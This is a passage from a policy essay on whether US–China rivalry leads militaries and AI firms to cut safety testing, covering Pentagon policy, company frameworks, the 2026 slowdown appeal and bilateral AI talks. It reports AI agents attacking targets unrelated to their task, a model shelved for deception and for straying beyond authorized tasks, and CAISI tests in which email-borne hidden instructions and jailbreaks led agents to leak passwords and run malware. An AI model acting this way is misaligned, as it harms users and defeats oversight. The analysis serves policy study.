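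Chinese military writers have also expressed doubts. Withers, Kim and Chiu cite *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), in which Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles. The experts who wrote them saw serious technological obstacles to using AI in war, and some doubted that commanders could trust it. Scharre heard similar skepticism from current and former officers. But the people who write articles or meet foreigners may not be the ones who approve weapons, and an officer who distrusts a system may still field it to meet a superior's deadline.

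Bresnick's study also came out before DeepSeek's models became widely popular in China. Withers, Kim and Chiu write in their CNAS paper that the PLA has been looking to use large language models throughout its command and intelligence systems. They cite a 2025 article on the Chinese military and police using DeepSeek. This is evidence that the PLA is adopting the models, but not of how carefully it checks them.

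The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (May 2026) described American commanders who had similar worries and were more hesitant than the Pentagon's leadership. In both countries, some officers are more cautious than the policies they have to carry out. Americans can read their government's policy and much of the criticism of it, but outsiders mostly have to guess what the PLA's leaders have ordered.

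There is also no public evidence that the PLA has shortened a test in response to Hegseth. Chinese academics do follow American policy. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai concluded from Trump's memorandum that the White House wanted to stop companies from interrupting or changing AI services that the military depends on. But the PLA may view the memorandum differently, and a Chinese planner could read it as a sign of haste or of tighter control.

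### The case for fielding sooner

Delay can also lead to deaths. In 1991 a timing error in its software kept a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. Withers, Kim and Chiu use the case to explain why the military invested so much in testing. But the case is also an argument for speed, because the Army had already corrected the software, and the new version reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

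The same reasoning applies to defenses against drones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drones kill five soldiers a month at a base and a new jammer would stop 60 percent of the attacks. Four more months of testing would then mean 12 deaths the jammer could have prevented. The extra testing would save lives overall only if it prevented more than 12 deaths later, for example by revealing that the jammer also brings down friendly aircraft. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quoted a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force as saying the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

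In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee also complained that the military had a "lagging pace" in buying innovative technology and was slow to learn from recent wars. The committee named China first among the adversaries that worried it.

Hegseth also regards field use as a kind of test. He wants operators to try AI tools, report problems within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Field use can reveal rare faults that trials on a test range would probably miss. If a fault appears once in every 1,000 uses, 100 trials have less than a 10 percent chance of revealing it, but troops who use the system 10,000 times will run into it about ten times.

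The harm from those ten failures depends on the system. If software misfiles a request for spare parts, a clerk will probably notice and correct it. If targeting software recommends the wrong building, people may die, and the crew that fired may never learn of the mistake. Field use is a good test only when operators can recognize a failure, survive it and report it to someone who will fix it. The Senate's proposed database would help with reporting, but having fewer experts in the testing office makes it harder to learn from the reports.

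### How CNAS authors have responded

Scharre has endorsed much of Hegseth's approach. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare*, published in March 2026, he wrote that the strategy "rightly focuses on speed" and that procedures for making AI trustworthy "will need to catch up". He did not mention the cuts to the testing office. His emphasis has changed since 2021, when he put better testing first.

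He still argues that unreliable weapons are self-defeating. After a Patriot battery shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the American military effectively stopped using the system for the rest of the invasion of Iraq because commanders no longer trusted it.

Other CNAS writers have focused on how to test quickly. Two months before Hegseth cut the office, Josh Wallin called for "agile and iterative" testing that keeps pace with the technology, in a report announced by CNAS (2025). Withers, Kim and Chiu, who think the urgency is justified, want exercises in which testers assume a model is working against its operators and see whether the safeguards stop it. They also advise agencies with sensitive missions to buy from at least two independent developers, so that one company's model can help check another's. Most of this work needs specialists, whom the Pentagon has been losing.

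Scharre argues that the military is slow to adopt AI because of rigid bureaucracies, slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change. He disagrees with Hegseth and Trump, and calls it "a fallacy" to blame policies or worries about ethics. If he is right, the Pentagon could field AI much sooner by signing contracts faster, and it gained very little time by dismissing its testers.

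## How AI companies have tested and released models since 2025

If the Pentagon deploys new models within 30 days of release, as Hegseth wants, it will depend heavily on the tests that companies ran before release. American companies mostly decide for themselves how long those tests last. Since 2025, they have rushed some tests and held back some models.

### Less time to test

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but OpenAI planned to give some testers less than a week with its o3 model. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

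That reply is partly convincing. An automated test can run thousands of questions through a model overnight, so a week of testing in 2025 could cover more than a week in 2023. But somebody has to think of the questions, and discoveries that take two months usually come from people trying things nobody had thought of.

The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter testing schedule, and the rivals it named were all American: Meta, Google and xAI. This is better evidence for a race to the bottom than most of Scharre's historical cases, because people close to the tests made the connection themselves. But the sources were unnamed, and they did not link the schedule to the Chinese government.

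Companies can also lower their standards without rushing. In the same month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had found the model's behavior slightly off. It released the update anyway because its automated tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. More time would not necessarily have helped, since OpenAI already had the testers' warning and gave more weight to what customers liked.

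### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Most large American developers have published frameworks describing the safeguards they will put in place as their models become more dangerous. Several of these frameworks let a company use weaker safeguards if its competitors do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause in a footnote. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

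Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already created a serious danger, Anthropic would add little to it by relaxing its own safeguards. This makes sense for some dangers. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one model, a second model with the same weakness may not make an attack much more likely. It makes less sense for loss of control, because each unsafe model is another chance for something to go wrong. As a hypothetical example, if two models each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, adding the second would raise the total risk from 10 to 19 percent.

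These clauses are the closest thing in company documents to the race to the bottom that CNAS writers describe. They apply to any rival, so a Chinese company could trigger them as easily as an American one. The clauses permit lower standards, but they don't show that any company has lowered them. Outsiders can at least watch for the public announcement that OpenAI has promised.

In February 2026, according to TIME, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

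This is how the leading team behaves in *Racing to the Precipice*. But the company has to decide for itself whether it is ahead and whether the risk is great, and it loses money if it decides that both are true.

### China as an argument against rules

Companies and officials have also cited competition with China in opposing regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws, warning that DeepSeek's progress showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, President Trump described a race with adversaries for supremacy and wrote that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

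It is hard to tell how much fear of China contributed to these requests. A company that dislikes fifty sets of state rules would oppose them even if China had no AI industry, and competition with China is the argument most likely to persuade Washington. But the argument can lower standards whether or not the people making it believe it, for example if Congress drops a bill on compulsory testing because members fear losing to China.

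Some people in the industry now reject this argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him on this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, although he criticizes much of Anthropic's strategy.

### The September 2026 appeal for a slowdown

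By the summer of 2026, some of the people building the most advanced models wanted to go slower. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which said that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Reece 2026). In September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

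A few days later, on September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. Amodei feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He thought that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

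Amodei proposed three steps. In the first, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. He noted that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

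Amodei ranked the possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release, perhaps under a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest. Amodei argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that doing so could make AI much safer.

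Competitors soon supported the proposal. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also admit outside evaluators and did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before working on safety. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the wider technology industry was split.

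In his essay, Amodei blamed a possible race to the bottom on "commercial incentives" and described China mainly as an obstacle to slowing down. This matters for CNAS's argument because, if he is right about the cause, American companies would be in a race to the bottom even without China, although China makes it harder for them to agree to stop.

Skeptics had reason to doubt the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race for market share and investors' money was dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. A company in first place gains if everyone slows down. That doesn't explain why Musk and Altman agreed, since a slowdown might have kept them behind Anthropic, but all three companies could still benefit if the same rules held back smaller or Chinese competitors.

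The appeal is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the models are, but better evidence of how the companies see their situation. Each could have slowed down alone at any time, but most of what they proposed depended on others doing the same, as one would expect if each feared losing customers by being the only careful company. Embedded evaluators could help with that problem, because a company that can confirm its rivals are keeping their promises has less reason to break its own.

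### How Washington and Beijing answered

President Trump rejected the idea almost at once. On September 13 he said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Trump also called Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was speaking on stage. Over the speaker, Trump told the audience that whatever Amodei had said "won't stop our progress".

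On September 29 the White House published an agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Its safety commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*) and cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

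The accord encouraged outside checks across the industry, which was part of what Amodei wanted, but it set no binding limit on speed. A company that keeps a voluntary promise can still lose customers to one that breaks it, which is the problem the appeal was supposed to solve.

Beijing objected mainly to the parts of Amodei's essay about China. He had written that everyone, and Americans in particular, would be in serious danger if China moved ahead in AI. He also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry criticized the essay. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt efforts to govern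 AI.

The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A longer Global Times article, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), accused the American companies of trying to keep their hold on the market and argued that they were still speeding up their work on computing power and new models while calling for restraint. A state newspaper has its own reasons to say this, but the claim about new models had some basis, as OpenAI released a new flagship two months later.

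Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States wanted China's help while restricting its access to the most powerful computers. Amodei could answer that a longer American lead would give the United States time to be careful. But to Beijing, his plan looks like an offer to slow down together after the United States has secured its lead. Stokes's recommendations for CNAS, which combine talks about AGI with efforts to keep American technology from China, face the same objection.

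### Models that companies held back

OpenAI has twice delayed a model called Astra. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the company postponed a launch in early September to strengthen cybersecurity safeguards. News emerged on September 28 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

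OpenAI had a finished model and strong competitors, but it gave up a planned release because of test results. This is the best single piece of evidence against a simple race to the bottom. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI also said that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

It is harder to judge how much OpenAI gave up. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited between two and seven weeks longer for a new flagship than originally planned. The newer model may already have been in development. OpenAI also made the decision two months after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, when another accident would have badly damaged its reputation. Still, competitive pressure did not force the company to release a model that had failed its tests.

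Delaying a release also doesn't prevent some dangers, because a company can keep using the unreleased model for its own research. One such model took part in the Hugging Face break-in. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, mentions reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI worry about unreleased models becoming too powerful to launch safely. If the main danger comes from models that a company uses to build better models, limiting internal use may matter more than delaying release.

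Outside evaluators could help here because they can see what happens before a release. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

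These arrangements give outsiders much more access than a few days with a finished model. An evaluator present during training can notice if the company drops a test or managers ignore a bad result. But both companies can presumably end the arrangements if they become inconvenient, and no evaluator can order a company to stop, whereas bank examiners are useful partly because regulators can punish the bank.

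Amodei (2026) has since proposed something closer to that in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of AI, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He wants states to be free to pass stronger rules in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with the law to protect companies from lawsuits. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI asked for relief from state laws.

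He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to follow its mission. He believes companies can compete to be safer, which he calls a "race to the top". He says other companies become more interested in a safety practice when new Anthropic employees tell them they joined because of it.

Mowshowitz thinks this happens, but he considers Anthropic's record mixed, because it made some decisions to its own disadvantage and put its own interests first in others. He adds that Anthropic is itself racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to hurry as well as to copy its safety practices. Amodei acknowledges this tension. A company that is ahead has more influence on others, but it also speeds up the whole field.

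Investors may make it harder for AI companies to be cautious. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its share price can now fall when it delays a product. OpenAI said in September that it would postpone its own share sale while it continued its safety work, which suggests that it saw a conflict between the two.

### Testing at Chinese developers

Drexel's case for a large American lead depends partly on his low opinion of Chinese safety culture. CNAS supports that opinion partly with an evaluation of DeepSeek's models published in September 2025 by CAISI, the federal testing body. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models.

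The test checked whether agents could be hijacked. A user gives an agent an ordinary task, such as handling email, and the testers hide an attacker's instruction in the material the agent has to read. A secure agent ignores the instruction and finishes the task. The hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, downloaded and ran harmful software, and passed on users' passwords, all in a simulated environment. In a separate test, CAISI used a common trick for getting around a model's safeguards, and DeepSeek's model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

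These differences are large enough that a business choosing a model for its email should take them seriously. But readers can't tell from a ratio of 12 how often the attacks worked. The rates could be 60 percent and 5 percent, or 6 percent and 0.5 percent, which would call for very different precautions. CAISI also downloaded the models and ran them on its own servers, so it did not measure any extra protection that DeepSeek adds to its own service. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the results to promote American AI.

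The more important limit is that the results are old. The DeepSeek model dated from May 2025, and developers have replaced both it and the American models several times since. CAISI's results are good evidence that DeepSeek was well behind on this kind of security in 2025, but they don't show whether it had cut tests because of a race with the United States or had never given the problem much attention.

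Chinese companies have also published little about their tests. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that only 3.6 percent, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. A company can test a model without publishing the results, but outsiders then can't know how well the model was tested.

She reports that this is changing quickly. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent tests for the most serious risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest Kimi model, and Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing its GLM 5.3 model in stages. Alibaba added safeguards to its newest flagship and did not offer the most powerful version for download.

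The decisions to keep a model closed and to hire an outside tester may matter most. Once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot recall it, and users can remove many of its safeguards. A company that keeps its model closed gives up some of the popularity that Chinese companies have gained by sharing their work, so this decision is harder to dismiss as publicity than a long report. Hiring an outside tester is also a good sign, but its value depends on what the company does if the tester finds a problem.

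The Chinese government requires more testing before release than the American government does. Companies generally have to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Reviewers then draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable.

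Most of those risks concern what a chatbot says, such as political subversion, discrimination or the disclosure of private information. An agent could therefore pass the assessment and still follow an instruction hidden in an email. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do much less to control models that people abroad download and run themselves. Baidu's six-month wait for approval in 2023 shows that the government is willing to slow a company down even during a race, though it has used that power mostly to control speech.

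China may be paying more attention to the dangers that worry American researchers. The third version of its AI safety framework, published in September 2026, explicitly adds loss of control, and officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life of an AI system. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading downloadable models and found early signs of the abilities a system would need to escape human control. The national AI safety association that Singer and colleagues described in 2025 was then mainly a way for existing institutes to represent China abroad, and it did not inspect companies' models as a regulator would.

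Drexel's view was therefore reasonable in 2025, at least for security and published testing. By late 2026 the largest Chinese companies were adopting some of the same practices as American ones, despite intense competition between the two countries. They may have done so because of the debate abroad, pressure from officials at home or a wish to win over foreign customers.

### American rivals or Chinese ones

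At least once, the head of an American AI company has named a Chinese rival and said his company would move faster. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the new competitor "invigorating" and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He did not say whether this would shorten any tests, but his statement is more direct evidence of pressure from Chinese competition than anything in Scharre's articles.

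DeepSeek threatened OpenAI in the same way Google does, by offering customers a good product, so Altman had a reason to respond even if he wasn't worried about China's military. "Pressure from China" can mean that the Chinese state is gaining power, which is the kind of rivalry CNAS mostly writes about, or that a Chinese company is taking customers.

Most of the pressure on American companies to shorten their tests seems to come from other American companies. The people who described OpenAI's shorter tests to the Financial Times blamed competition with American rivals. Amodei blames commercial incentives. The strongest American models have usually been closer to one another than to the best Chinese ones, so if OpenAI delays a release by a few weeks, it is more likely to fall behind Anthropic or Google than DeepSeek. These companies also compete for the same investors and researchers. Cheap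 Chinese models probably add to the pressure on products where price matters more than performance.

The obvious way to relieve competitive pressure on American AI companies is a rule that applies to all of them, so that none loses customers to another by testing for an extra month. Fear of China is one of the main arguments against such a rule, and it has probably done more to lower safety standards by discouraging regulation than by making any particular company rush.

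It is also why American companies have used so little of the national lead for safety work. A lead of some months over China does not belong to any one company. If OpenAI takes two of those months to run tests, the United States is still ahead of China, but OpenAI may no longer be ahead of its American rivals. OpenAI lost a few weeks by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but Anthropic and Google kept working, so the American lead may not have shrunk at all.

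The companies could use the American lead to slow down together if the government required it or allowed them to coordinate. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger, and that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the lead. This plan relies on chip controls to keep China from catching up in the meantime. If the lead is only a matter of months and chips get past the controls, the companies may not have a year for that research.

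Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks a slowdown of even a year or two would be far too short. He expects that making superintelligence safe would require many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If negotiation failed, he would have American companies go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down.

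Lifland's fallback is the only version of Drexel's strategy in which the United States clearly uses its lead for safety. It requires a government willing to hold back its own companies while they are ahead. In September 2026 the companies asked for help slowing down, and the administration told them to press ahead.

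## What US–China talks show about cooperation on safety

A slowdown as long as the one Lifland wants would need China's agreement, and Bill Drexel doubted in April 2025 that China would agree to much. His case for a decisive American lead depends partly on that doubt. If Beijing is willing to cooperate, the United States has less reason to sacrifice other things for a lead.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

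American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides announced no agreement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi themselves achieved more in Lima on November 16, 2024, when both affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made this commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official was still publicly urging China and Russia to match it. Two months before the Lima meeting, China had declined to endorse a declaration on military AI that about 60 countries supported at a conference in Seoul.

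The promise was easy to make, since neither government was known to want a computer to launch its missiles. It provides for no inspections and does not cover software that warns of an attack or recommends a response, so an officer could still have only a few minutes to approve a decision that a machine had largely shaped. Still, Xi's promise is evidence against the view that Beijing will not agree to anything on military AI.

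Beijing's record of suspending talks over other disputes gives Drexel better support, because it makes China hard to rely on in an emergency. In 2022, China cut off several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024, it suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to the island.

But Washington has also refused to join agreements. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a general statement on AI that the United States rejected. A year later, neither country endorsed a declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain.

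### New York and Washington, 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to set up a channel for talks on AI. The first session took place four months later, during trade negotiations in New York. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was apparently the two governments' first official session on AI since they met in Geneva 28 months earlier.

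Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the session, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Both are senior enough to get decisions made, and they already meet regularly about trade. But neither of them tests AI models or commands drones, and because they mainly negotiate over tariffs, either side could easily trade a safety measure for an economic concession.

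Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that Bessent described plans for an emergency hotline and for a shared understanding of major risks, such as AI agents that escape control. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, after which both governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the announcements from the White House and China's State Council, which are nearly identical. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026", while the State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" and gave the date as "in November 2026". The White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean the talks are only about systems that outperform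 people at nearly everything.

The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the term does not appear in the Chinese text. The name itself matters little, but the difference is a reason to look for Chinese confirmation when American officials describe what Xi has accepted.

The US–China dialogue covers testing and serious incidents "without a commitment to slow AI development", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The summit came two weeks after the heads of the largest American AI companies had asked for a slower pace. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

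### Shenzhen and the November deadline

On November 10, Bessent said Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on November 19. Trump then told NBC that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI.

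Bessent described a more specific agreement in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". This would extend the Lima commitment from nuclear weapons to conventional war.

The Chinese account is vaguer. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, a report from the state news agency Xinhua, Xiong (2026) writes that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain "under human control". The report does not mention military decisions. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's account but do not confirm it.

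Even Bessent's version leaves unclear how a person must be "involved" and which actions count as major. A person might be involved by approving each strike, or by approving a week-long operation in which drones choose their own targets. A collision between two patrol drones, the kind of accident Scharre has discussed, might not count as major.

It is unclear whether the dialogue met by its November deadline. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting and Bessent's remarks afterward don't mention a session. On November 24, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next session for that month. Officials may have met quietly, or they may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said who would staff the incident channel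 or what would happen after an alert. A missed deadline would fit Drexel's low expectations, but there is no public evidence that Beijing caused a delay.

### Which agreements could reduce corner-cutting

Most of the measures the US and Chinese governments have discussed would help them deal with an accident, but few would give anyone a reason to finish safety tests.

| Measure | Position in late November 2026 | Likely effect on corner-cutting |
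|---|---|---|
| Limits on the pace of development | No commitment | Large, if each side can check on the other |
| The same minimum tests before release | Suggested in a commentary | Large for the tests it covers |
| Exchange of testing methods | Expected by Bessent | Small to moderate |
| Warnings about incidents | Channel agreed, procedures not public | Small |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Described by Bessent, not confirmed by Xinhua | Small |

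Suppose a Chinese AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down computers at an American port. Without a warning, officials in Washington would have to guess whether China had attacked. A prompt message from Beijing, with technical details that helped the port stop the agent, could prevent retaliation. But the message would come after the developer had skipped whatever test would have caught the problem.

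The channel would also work only if the developer knew what had happened and the other side answered. No hotline could have carried a warning during the week before OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Chinese negotiators seem to have thought about some of these problems. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article on Wallstreetcn by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, draws on people involved in the talks. It calls for rules on which incidents a country must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to report. It also argues that without a record of past incidents, nobody can learn how the risks develop. Such a record could improve testing, because each failure would give testers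 in both countries something new to look for. But governments would probably hide failures if they expected a report to bring new sanctions.

Exchanging testing methods could affect decisions earlier. In the cyber example discussed with Scharre's argument, officials skip their remaining tests if they see more than a 20 percent chance that their rival will deploy first. Suppose they put the chance at 30 percent, and Chinese officials then show them convincing evidence of a long testing program. If that lowers their estimate to 15 percent, they finish their tests, even though neither country has promised to slow down.

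Bessent's proposed exchange, however, is about advanced models before release. The fear of coming second is greatest over secret cyber tools, and neither military would reveal much about those. The exchange also wouldn't do much for an American company that mainly worries about other American companies.

A common minimum standard would deal with both kinds of commercial rival. Abiri, who criticized the "Regulation Sacrifice" in 2025, suggests in his Caixin commentary that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Both governments could, for example, require every developer to check whether its agents follow instructions hidden in emails. Such a pre-release rule would not cover models that companies use only internally.

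Under a shared requirement, China would have to extend its mandatory assessments beyond chatbot output, and the United States would have to make testing mandatory, which Trump has resisted.

The two sides would first have to agree on what they are trying to prevent. The first questions on the list for the dialogue in Yuyuan Tantian's article are which situations count as a major risk and which behavior counts as a serious loss of control. Agreement is difficult because Beijing's idea of safety includes political control, and an American official would not want to help improve tests for political speech. Agreeing about agents that copy themselves or break into other computers should be easier.

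Limits on the pace of development would do the most to prevent a race to the bottom on safety, because they would reduce what each side could gain by hurrying. They are also the hardest to enforce. A government can check whether a company has published a test report, but checking that nobody is secretly training a more powerful model would require inspections that neither country has accepted.

A rule about human involvement in military decisions addresses the speed of warfare, not the quality of testing. An army could obey it and still give its officers badly tested software. An outside inspector would also struggle to tell whether a drone that waited for approval in peacetime would do so in war.

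### What the unofficial talks have added

Experts began discussing many of these ideas before their governments did. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. The next year, two leading participants, the retired American general John Allen and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, published companion essays on how the two countries could reduce the risks. Fu discussed making some targets off-limits to weapons that use AI.

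Scientists have held separate meetings on loss of control. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed a statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Neither government has adopted this rule, which is close to the limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei proposed two and a half years later.

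The Lima statement is the strongest candidate for a success of the unofficial talks. Carnegie's 2021 grant to CNAS was for an expert dialogue that covered the same subject among others, and the experts may have helped by finding out what the other side would accept. But the United States and two of its allies had already made the commitment on their own, so the idea could easily have reached the leaders in other ways.

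Participants were hopeful in the autumn of 2026. Yuyuan Tantian's article is based partly on conversations with a central participant in the unofficial talks, a former OpenAI engineer, and California state senator Jerry McNerney. It concludes that both sides are willing to cooperate and the prospects are better than a few months earlier. McNerney suggested that California could try some forms of cooperation first because the federal government might move slowly. People who organize or join such talks tend to think them worthwhile, and none of those quoted could commit either national government to anything.

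### How Beijing sees American motives

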